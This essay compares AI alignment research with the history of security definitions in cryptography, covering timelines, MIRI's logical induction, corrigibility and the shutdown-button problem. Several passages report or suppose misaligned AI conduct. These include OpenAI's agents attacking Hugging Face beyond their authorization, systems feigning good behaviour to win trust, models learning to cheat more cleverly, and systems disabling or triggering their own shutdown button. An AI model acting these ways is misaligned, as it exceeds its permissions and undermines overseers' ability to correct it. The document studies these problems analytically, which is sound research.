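Some of this ambiguity might disappear if researchers had a definition. Before 1982, cryptographers couldn't agree whether the single bit that leaked from every knapsack ciphertext mattered. Now they treat far smaller leaks as breaks. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), Carlini explains that an attack on a cipher only has to reveal something about some data with a probability above 2⁻¹²⁸ or so, but when he attacks a language model to steal its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, he wants to recover all of them. Even with a definition, alignment researchers would probably still have to judge what a person's instructions meant, which cryptographers rarely have to do.

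### How much a clean record can show

Alignment researchers have one clear advantage over early cryptographers. They can measure how often a known kind of failure happens by running a model thousands of times and counting the failures. Early cryptographers used statistics to attack ciphers, but they had no comparable way to assess how secure a cipher was, because they couldn't sample from attacks that nobody had invented.

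Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it runs, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be fairly confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, which is useful information of a kind nobody had about Enigma.

It still falls far short of the standards in Evans's comparison. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs will fail about 1,000 times in a million. Showing by testing alone that a failure rate is below 2⁻³² would take about 13 billion runs without a failure, and 2⁻¹²⁸ would take about 10³⁹. Cryptographers get such figures from proofs and from assumptions about what attackers can compute, not from testing.

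The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An attacker will look for the rare inputs that cause a failure, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed. A capable model may also encounter situations that nobody thought to test, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

The Hugging Face agents didn't act independently either. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% quickly joined in. Researchers testing those agents separately might have measured a lone agent's failure rate accurately and still been badly wrong about the group.

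Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations of AI systems to predict which new failures the next generation will have. Researchers could then write tests for those failures in advance. So far this is only a proposal, and it would work only if new failures resemble old ones closely enough to predict.

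## Whether alignment can afford decades of break and fix

Developers can repair a failure only if they notice it in time, as cryptographers usually could. Cryptographers were able to spend decades breaking and fixing ciphers because the damage from each break was limited, users could replace the broken scheme, somebody survived to learn from it, and nobody needed security definitions by a particular date. Alignment researchers can work this way for as long only if the same conditions hold for AI.

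### What cryptographers could count on

Broken ciphers sometimes did serious damage. Reading Enigma helped the Allies sink German submarines, and VENONA exposed Soviet spies. But the losses fell mostly on the people who had relied on the cipher, and others could study the failure afterwards. AI failures have been similar so far. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outsiders published an investigation within two months.

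Users could also replace a broken cipher, because a cipher can't resist being replaced, but they were often slow to do it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the cryptographer Boaz Barak gives the example of MD5, a popular hash function. Researchers knew by 1996 that it had weaknesses, and practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it much faster. That doesn't help if someone has stolen a copy, or if the system is capable enough to stop people from switching it off.

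Break and fix also requires somebody to find out about the failure. German commanders learned nothing from the break of Enigma because they didn't know about it, and an AI system that concealed its failures would leave its developers in the same position.

Cryptography had no deadline, which may be its biggest difference from alignment. Nobody had yet defined semantic security in 1981, and nothing terrible happened as a result. Banks used DES, and it was good enough. But if developers are going to build AI systems too capable to control, alignment researchers need some of their answers before those systems exist.

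### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known argument that alignment can't rely on break and fix. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argues that an unaligned system above some level of capability would kill everyone, leaving nobody to repair it, so researchers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try".

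Alignment researchers can experiment on weaker systems first. But they then have to trust that what worked in safe conditions will also work in dangerous ones, which they could not test. Yudkowsky doubts that it will. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, so new problems may appear, and old ones that a patch seemed to fix may return.

One such problem is a system that behaves well so that its operators will trust it. Yudkowsky guesses that this might appear midway through the sequence of problems. If there were 20 problems in all, about ten would then first appear in systems that might already be deceiving the people studying them.

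Researchers also have limited time. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would delay this but not prevent it.

He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He doesn't ask for proof, and would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument therefore doesn't depend on alignment needing anything as strict as a security definition.

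He does think that simple, reliable ideas take a long time to find, and his example comes from machine learning. Each unit in a neural network passes its input through an activation function. For decades, most networks used sigmoid functions, such as

1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

whose slope is never more than ¼. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the network and multiplies it by this slope at every layer. If we ignore the network's other multipliers, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size. The replacement, called ReLU, is just

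max(x, 0).

A ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal passes through at full strength. Yudkowsky expects researchers facing the first critical try to have only the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

The example is less discouraging than it looks, because researchers already had the function and mainly failed to notice how useful it was. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a vision network in 1969, about forty years before it became popular. Authenticated encryption also came late partly because nobody was looking for it. Having more people look might shorten such delays, though it would help less with ideas that are hard to find.

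### Christiano and Barak on learning in advance

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that there would be a first critical try, but argued that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before it. Developers keep training their models as the models become more capable, so he saw no reason to expect one drastic leap from safe systems to dangerous ones.

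He also thought researchers could study deception in advance. Unless they solve it, they fail regardless of the other problems. Solving it would let them study the remaining problems in systems that aren't deceiving them. In the example with 20 problems, the ten late ones would then be no harder to observe than the rest.

But Christiano conceded that people can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He concluded that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists. The history of SSL and TLS fits this view. Online shopping grew for two decades on protocols with known flaws, because customers could still buy things when the padding was insecure.

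Barak is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about a single failure because he thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He also expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, which would make lessons from today's models useful later. But he doesn't expect ordinary trial and error to be fast enough.

Barak compares AI with aviation, where strong incentives and careful work have reduced fatal accidents to about one in 16 million flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. At a steady rate, the risk would halve every seven and a half years and fall by only 17% in two years. Barak writes that AI doesn't have 50 years. Aviation engineers could also track one simple outcome, whether a plane landed safely, but general AI systems can fail in as many ways as people can misuse their intelligence.

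Yudkowsky's argument depends on three premises: that some failure will be irreversible, that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over well enough, and that nobody can postpone the dangerous systems for long. Christiano accepts the first and disputes the second, but his optimism also assumes that developers will act on what they learn. Barak disputes the first, and his worry about time assumes only that AI can do serious harm before institutions adapt.

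Cryptography offers some evidence that a definition can remain useful after a scheme that meets it fails. Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme failed against chosen-ciphertext attacks, but later cryptographers could keep the core of their definition and give the adversary more power. Alignment researchers who have methods that work on today's models, but no definition, may have nothing that carries over to later models.

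The evidence from 2026 partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, he said, were that the AI did not aim to take over completely or see humans as obstacles to overcome. If he is right, weaker systems do reveal dangerous behaviour in advance, as he predicted. But he also said that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by problems returning after a patch. Christiano now puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can.

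### Eight lags against the forecasts

How much time researchers have depends on when AI becomes that capable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, a milestone called the automated coder. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

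Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The automated coder is a different milestone, so the gap between the dates alone doesn't show how much their views changed.

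Other forecasters expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

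We can compare these dates with the definitional lags of the eight cryptographic primitives, which had a median of 19 years:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Years from late 2026 | Lags short enough to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | About 1 | 0 of 8 |
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Under 2 | 0 of 8 |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Under 4 | 0 of 8 |
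| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | About 14 | 1 of 8 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 | About 24 | 5 of 8 |

A first definition that needed more work might still be useful, but even the quickest of those took six years.

None of these dates is a deadline in Yudkowsky's sense, because a company could have an automated coder without having a system that could overpower anyone. But automated research could make later milestones arrive quickly. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

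The table also counts from 2026, although people have worked on alignment for years. A lag of 19 years would end in 2035 if we counted from 2016, when the phrase "AI alignment" appeared, and would have ended in 2020 if we counted from 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*. Counting from 2001, alignment has already gone 25 years without a definition, as long as key exchange did, and only garbled circuits and authenticated encryption took longer. We can't tell from the cryptographic record whether such a long wait means that a definition is nearly due or that this one is unusually hard.

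There are good reasons to doubt the shortest forecasts. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they rely on benchmarks whose tasks are much tidier than real work. His analysis of OpenAI's internal data found that the length of real research tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

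The forecasters' record is another reason for caution. Less than three months before the November update, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now estimate it is. A model that was so wrong about the present could be wrong about 2027 in either direction. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the 2027 date, because even 2040 leaves less time than seven of the eight primitives took.

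### What an extra year or two would buy

Several people have responded by asking for more time. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that would provide an extra year or two. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance that AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

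To get a rough idea of what a delay is worth, suppose the wait for a lasting definition has a median of 19 years, and the chance of finding one is the same every year until someone does. The chance of finding it within n years is then

1 − 2^(−n/19).

The chance is 7% over two years and 14% over four, so two extra years would double it. The assumption overstates the chance over short periods, since none of the eight lags was under eight years. It might be too pessimistic if many more people now work on alignment than worked on cryptographic definitions in the 1980s.

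An extra year would help more if researchers already had a first definition. Cryptographers took one year to go from Naor and Yung's definition of chosen-ciphertext security to Rackoff and Simon's stronger one, and two years to go from authenticated encryption to the version with headers. In both cases they knew what was missing. Researchers could also use extra time for work that doesn't depend on definitions, such as improving monitoring and security, and that alone could make Amodei's proposal worthwhile.

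A pause could fail if other developers catch up. Yudkowsky made this objection in 2022, and Christiano's concern about theft is a version of it. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that if developers delayed a very powerful system for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of someone leaking or stealing it. Christiano therefore wants better security first, so that developers can safely slow down later.

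### Using AI to shorten the lag

AI might also help people find definitions sooner. In 2022 Christiano expected AI systems to generate ideas, spot problems in them and suggest changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He accepted that this wouldn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, there may be little reason to think AI systems will. But he rejected the argument that self-improving AI would quickly become lethal, because he expected AI to speed up work on alignment as well as capabilities.

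Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally might not be enough. Suppose alignment needs 19 more years of work at today's pace, while dangerous AI needs four. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, alignment takes 3.8 years and dangerous AI takes 0.8, so dangerous AI still comes first. For alignment to finish first, AI would have to speed it up more than 19/4 = 4.75 times as much as it speeds up capabilities. Developers could narrow this gap by giving more of their computing power to safety. Barak wants them always to reserve a fixed and sufficiently large share for it. He rejects the idea of building an AI scientist first and having it solve alignment before anyone deploys powerful systems, because he expects companies to have deployed AI agents widely by the time such a scientist exists.

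Whether AI helps alignment more than capabilities depends partly on which skills it acquires first. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes a test of "research taste", or scientific judgement, on eight tasks from AI development. The best model beat the human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The test covered designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing the problem, which people who write definitions often have to do themselves. Cryptographers had the mathematics they needed to define garbled circuits years before anyone thought to do so.

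AI may be more useful for testing definitions that have already been proposed. Christiano argues that in nearly every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. This is true of attacks on ciphers, and often of proofs. Checking that a definition says what people meant is harder, and researchers were still finding flaws in universal composability 25 years after Canetti introduced it. But a counterexample to a definition is usually easy to verify, as with Rackoff's example against Bellare and Rogaway's 1995 definition. An AI system that searched for counterexamples could shorten the time between a first definition and a lasting one, even if people had to write the first one.

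Researchers would also have to trust the system's other work, which is a problem if they don't yet know how to align it. Patel reports that Christiano doesn't give any current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves as progress accelerates. Researchers could easily detect a false counterexample, but they might miss a gap in a plausible definition, whether the AI left it by mistake or on purpose.

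### When a nearly right idea is worse than none

Wei Dai worried that if researchers run out of time, ideas close to the right one could do more harm than having none, because people would feel safer than they are. This could happen even if the ideas work fairly well. Suppose a company plans to deploy ten AI systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A new alignment method halves the risk from each system, and the company is so reassured that it deploys 30 instead. The chance of at least one disaster rises to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

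People did become overconfident in this way about ciphers, including Enigma and the RC4 cipher that many websites adopted after BEAST. But the harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. If a company would deploy the same 30 systems with or without the new method, the method reduces the chance of a disaster from 45% to 26%. Dai's worry therefore applies most to developers who would hold back without reassurance. For example, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly in safety tests, and might have released it if those tests had been slightly less thorough.

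Stating a nearly right idea precisely may also make it less dangerous. Rackoff could show that Bellare and Rogaway's definition was too weak because it specified exactly what the adversary was allowed to do. If a company says only that its model is "aligned", critics have no claim that precise to test, and may not discover a mistake until the model fails.

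## Deconfusion research, an attempt to reach definitions sooner

Alignment researchers can wait to learn from failures what they need to define, or they can look for definitions directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known organisation to have done the latter. It published a mathematical research agenda in 2014, and in a 2018 post its director, Nate Soares, called such work deconfusion and explained its purpose.

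### Naming the problem

Deconfusion means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example is infinity. When he was ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians, such as Georg Cantor, worked out coherent concepts, and a student can now learn these without being as good a mathematician as Cantor.

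Soares thought that alignment researchers still lacked such concepts. A program that plays Go seems unlikely to take over the world, however powerful its computer, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. But it is hard to say what counts as reasoning about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who thinks spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world, even though his picture of it is badly wrong, while a chess program is not. Soares concluded that researchers couldn't yet state the alignment problem precisely, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

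This was sometimes true in cryptography. Goldwasser and Micali published their definition and a scheme that met it in the same paper. But the first candidate scheme for obfuscation came 12 years after a workable definition, and multiparty computation had protocols long before it had a definition.

MIRI wanted the concepts before anyone built artificial general intelligence because developers could build it without them. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, which required no understanding of intelligence. It also selected people for passing on their genes, but they came to want other things and invented birth control. Soares feared that developers would train a powerful system in much the same way and find that it pursued something they hadn't intended.

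He expected progress to come from small groups. This fits cryptography, where five people contributed to seven of the eight first definitions. He also thought researchers could clear up some confusions only after clearing up others, so adding people might not speed up the work much.

Unlike cryptographers, MIRI decided to keep most new results private by default, because they might help others build more capable AI and because its researchers thought more freely in private. It accepted that it would get less feedback from outsiders as a result. Such feedback was important in cryptography, where outsiders such as Charles Rackoff found flaws in other people's definitions.

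### Prices for mathematical statements

MIRI's best-developed result is in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which addresses how sure a reasoner should be of a mathematical statement it hasn't had time to check. An AI system faces this problem whenever it has to predict what a program will do without running it, and the program may be the system itself.

Ordinary probability theory can't describe the uncertainty of someone who hasn't done a calculation. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A true mathematical statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner that follows the rule must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

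In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with an argument about betting. If your beliefs break the rules, a bookmaker can offer you a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to you but together lose you money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can also do this just by knowing more mathematics than you, so only a reasoner who knows every logical fact is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the argument but limited the bookmaker to efficient strategies. Goldwasser and Micali had similarly adapted Shannon's perfect secrecy by considering only observers with realistic computing power.

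In the 2016 version, the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every statement each day. The price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true, and a share pays $1 if it is. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds theorems to a list. Traders buy and sell at the published prices, and an efficient trader must plan its trades for day n in time polynomial in n.

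Write Vₙ(W) for the value on day n of everything a trader has bought and sold, counting the cash it has spent, if the truth turns out to be W. Here W is any assignment of true and false to all statements that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if

the numbers Vₙ(W), over all days n and all such W, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

A trader exploits a reasoner's prices if it can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can do this.

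For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has less than $5 at risk before then. After 1,000 days it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If someone then proves that at least one of the two is true, the trader's shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one.

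### The same form as a cryptographic definition

Logical induction has the parts of a security definition, as a comparison with the pseudorandom generator shows:

| | Pseudorandom generator | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | A function that stretches a short string | A list of prices for each day |
| Opponent | Any efficient distinguisher | Any efficient trader |
| Opponent succeeds by | Telling the output from random bits noticeably better than by guessing | Making unlimited profit at limited risk |
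| Proof that one exists | None | Yes, with a very slow algorithm |

The proofs also work like reductions. Suppose a reasoner assigns probabilities to statements that particular digits of π are 7s, for digits too far out to calculate in time. If no efficient method can find a pattern in them, the probability should settle at 10%. If it stayed at 7% instead, a trader could buy a share for 7 cents, wait for the slow process to settle it, and then buy another. After 1,000 shares, the trader would have spent $70 and about 100 shares would have paid $1 each, for a profit of about $30 that would keep growing. So anyone whose probabilities failed to settle at 10% would be exploitable, just as anyone who broke the Goldwasser-Micali scheme could recognise squares.

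Garrabrant and colleagues could prove that a logical inductor exists only after ruling out traders who switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changes. Such traders cause a problem with the statement "This statement's price today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a trader should buy; otherwise it is false and the trader should sell. If the trader switches abruptly, no price is stable. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that at some price between buying and selling the trader does neither. The algorithm combines more and more traders each day and looks for prices at which the combination can't profit.

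There is good evidence that the definition is right. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner, and noted that no reasoner can have them all because some conflict. They designed the algorithm to have only two: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten more followed from the design. Lipton counted expected consequences like these as evidence for a definition.

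The definition is weaker than most in cryptography in two ways. It constrains only long-run behavior, so a reasoner could publish absurd prices for the first trillion days and still qualify. It also lets the reasoner take far longer to set its prices than any trader takes to plan, whereas a useful cipher has to withstand attackers who do much more work than its users. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

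It is even further from a definition of alignment. A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, takes no actions, and can't choose which questions to think about. A system trying to seize control would benefit from good mathematical beliefs as much as a harmless one would. MIRI hoped the theory would help people understand systems that reason about themselves, which might be necessary before anyone could define an aligned one.

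### Five requirements for a system that accepts correction

Corrigibility is much closer to what people want from alignment. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, although most goals give it a reason to resist. They studied the simplest case, a system with a shutdown button. Its designers have one utility function, N, which scores how well it does its normal task, and another, S, which scores how well it shuts down. The problem is to combine N and S into a single function that makes the system

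1. shut down if someone presses the button
2. not prevent anyone from pressing it
3. not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it
4. build other systems, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey the button
5. otherwise do its normal task as well as it can.

The obvious method is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10, shutting down when told is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If disabling it reduces the value of the task by 1, the system gets 10 − 1 = 9 by disabling it, so it does. If shutting down is worth 20 instead of 4, leaving the button alone is worth 15, but getting someone to press it is worth 20, so the system might do something alarming to get shut down.

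The first serious proposal was to make the two cases equally attractive. In Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator, unless it didn't care whether the explosives went off. Soares and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which the system receives compensation when someone presses the button. If it has taken action a, its utility is then

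S + E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The last term cancels S on average, so the system expects E[N | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. It won't pay even a tiny cost to change the chance of a press, and it still shuts down when told. But it now plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

This breaks the fourth requirement. Suppose the system is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take an extra minute. The system won't spend that minute, however dangerous the machines would be if they kept running after someone pressed the button.

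It can also break the third. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so a system that assumes nobody will press it expects 10 and builds the arm. A system that couldn't reach its own button might plan to do damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

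Soares and colleagues thought that better reasoning about hypothetical situations might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder, because the fourth and fifth requirements are in tension and nobody had said how much of its normal work a system should give up to stay correctable. Even the meaning of "shut down" was unclear, since a system halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped at once, but might need days to stop safely. They described the problem as "wide-open".

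The five requirements resemble the lists of properties that researchers once used for multiparty computation. Comparison with a trusted party replaced those lists, and the ban on exploitation replaced a similar list in logical induction. Nobody has found a single condition that can replace the list for corrigibility, and researchers don't even agree on what the list should contain. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) drop the third requirement and propose AI whose goal is to be shut down, so that a system that escaped human control would switch itself off. They argue that the problem raised in 2015, that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, is not so serious.

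### A claimed guarantee

A paper accepted for AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026 claims to give the first rigorous guarantee of corrigibility. Its author replaces the single utility function with five, in strict order of priority. The system must defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid actions it can't reverse, and only then do its task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on any of the other four.

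The paper proves that in a mathematical game with a person and an off switch, the best strategy for such a system is corrigible, however irrational the person is. The result extends to games with many steps and to systems that the first one builds. If the system has learned its objectives with small errors, the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to those errors.

When the author presented the work online, one reader objected that strict priorities work badly under uncertainty. If one plan leaves a one-in-a-million chance that the off switch will fail and another leaves two in a million, the system must choose the first, even if the second is far better for the task. Some difference like this nearly always exists, so the task might never affect what the system does. The author replied that the four safety objectives test only the next step and don't require forecasts. Waiting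 for approval, for instance, always passes the first test. The reader accepted this as mathematics but thought it would be hard to make a real AI system so short-sighted.

Another reader asked where the list forbids killing everyone, which would leave nobody to correct the system. The author replied that the fourth objective could cover this, because killing everyone would remove so many later options, and that the second could be extended to cover it too. The question is a useful test of the definition, and cryptographers routinely test each other's work this way. The answer suggests that designers still have to decide which irreversible effects the objectives measure.

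The guarantee applies only to a system that has these five objectives. Nobody knows how to train a language model to have them or how to check whether it does, and the author acknowledges that how well the approach would work with current models is an open question. So the result is probably best understood as progress on what corrigibility could mean, and it doesn't yet give developers a way to achieve it.

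### A vague path to safer systems

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, reviewed the case for MIRI's kind of research and found that the way it was supposed to help with alignment "has been vague". They distinguished four arguments that people had conflated. The most modest is that the research produces some useful insights. The second is that alignment is hopeless while people are so confused about agents and reasoning. The third is that a precise theory of rationality would let people build a safe system from the ground up. The most ambitious is that such a theory would let them predict the behaviour of any AI system, however its developers built it.

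The third argument needs a theory that lets people understand and predict how at least one advanced system will act, while the fourth needs a theory that does this for all of them. Cryptographers mostly needed only the weaker kind of result, because if they couldn't analyse one cipher, they could recommend another. Alignment researchers could do the same only if developers were willing to abandon the systems they had. They might not be, since the makers of web browsers were slow to make much smaller changes.

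Critics challenged each of the stronger arguments. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a theory of rationality could ever be precise enough to support several further layers of reasoning. Paul Christiano suspected that good reasoning is inherently messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI was precise but hadn't been applicable to real systems. Wei Dai worried that the research might speed up AI capabilities, and gave this as one reason he had stopped working on decision theory.

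MIRI replied that nobody should expect to use logical induction directly. Soares wrote that a few years earlier, people couldn't write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now they could. The theory was evidence that they had become less confused. This answers Dewey's objection, but it makes progress hard to measure. MIRI conceded that, for the time being, outsiders would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments. A cryptographer who claimed to understand encryption better could, by contrast, produce a scheme and invite people to attack it.

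Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, has warned that formalising an idea too early can mislead people about it. The work on corrigibility shows how this might happen. The 2015 paper treats a system as maximising a utility function, and much of the later discussion is about how to combine such functions. Utility maximisation might be the wrong way to describe a language model. Soares and colleagues anticipated this objection, calling the shutdown button a toy model and saying that the eventual framework would probably look nothing like theirs.

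Early definitions in cryptography were often wrong too, and people discovered the errors by writing the definitions down. The coin example similarly exposed a flaw in utility indifference that would have been easy to miss in an informal description. The danger Shimi describes seems greatest when researchers stop comparing a definition with what they wanted it to capture, or when developers rely on it before others have tried to break it.

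### What became of the programme

MIRI lost confidence in the approach. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on the research it had announced two years earlier, and said it was considering changing strategy. By early 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The team that had continued its older mathematical work left that year. MIRI never published most of the newer research, so outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or just needed more time.

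The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has worked on a related question by trying to formalise what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour. Researchers who work on mathematical theories of alignment have also held conferences, and the researcher who wrote the corrigibility proof spoke at one in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute helped fund that proof.

In March 2026 Villa and colleagues began instead with systems that people already use. Their immediate subject was access control, which limits what an AI agent may do on a user's behalf. Designers had proposed several methods, but these were hard to compare without a common definition. Villa and colleagues defined two games, one to test whether the system works properly when nobody attacks it and one to test whether it withstands an attacker.

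Researchers have already used the framework to prove that the usual approach to keeping training data confidential conflicts with usefulness. They recommend leaving private data out of training or giving the model's outputs only to people allowed to see that data. They also show that designers can split the test for a good answer into separate tests for helpfulness and harmlessness, and handle each with a different part of the system. Cryptographers similarly prove properties of large protocols one part at a time.

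But Villa and colleagues leave the content of those tests to others. If a user asks when her next meeting is, the answer "the one which follows your current meeting" is correct but useless. If a developer wants its model to teach people that elephants can fly, a model that does so meets the definition. We can use the framework to determine whether an attacker can push a system away from its objectives, but not whether anyone should want those objectives.

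### Starting from theory or from a failure

Shannon reached his definition of secrecy from a general theory of information, while Goldwasser and Micali were trying to explain what was wrong with a particular protocol, mental poker. Logical induction is more like Shannon's definition, in that it came from theory, it seems to be right, and hardly anyone can use it. Shannon's definition still helped the people who came after him, so being hard to use is not a reason to dismiss logical induction.

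All eight primitives in the comparison of definitional lags had schemes or detailed proposals before they had rigorous definitions. Even Shannon could test his definition on the one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam had described more than twenty years earlier. Cryptographers could check whether a definition rejected the schemes they knew were bad and accepted at least one that seemed good. People working on corrigibility in 2015 had to invent their test cases, and they had no system they agreed was corrigible.

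Logical induction offers some evidence that deliberate effort can produce a definition sooner. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem of uncertainty about logical facts by 1950, and philosophers returned to it occasionally for decades. MIRI put the problem on its agenda in 2014 and had a definition two years later. But MIRI's work on corrigibility, which started at about the same time, has not produced an accepted definition in more than a decade. Perhaps effort helped more with logical uncertainty because that problem had mostly been neglected, whereas the main obstacle to defining corrigibility is the difficulty of the problem itself.

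Researchers now also have real failures to work from, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Any proposed definition of staying within authorization has to count that attack as a violation while still allowing the same agents to attack the computers OpenAI had set up for them to practise on.
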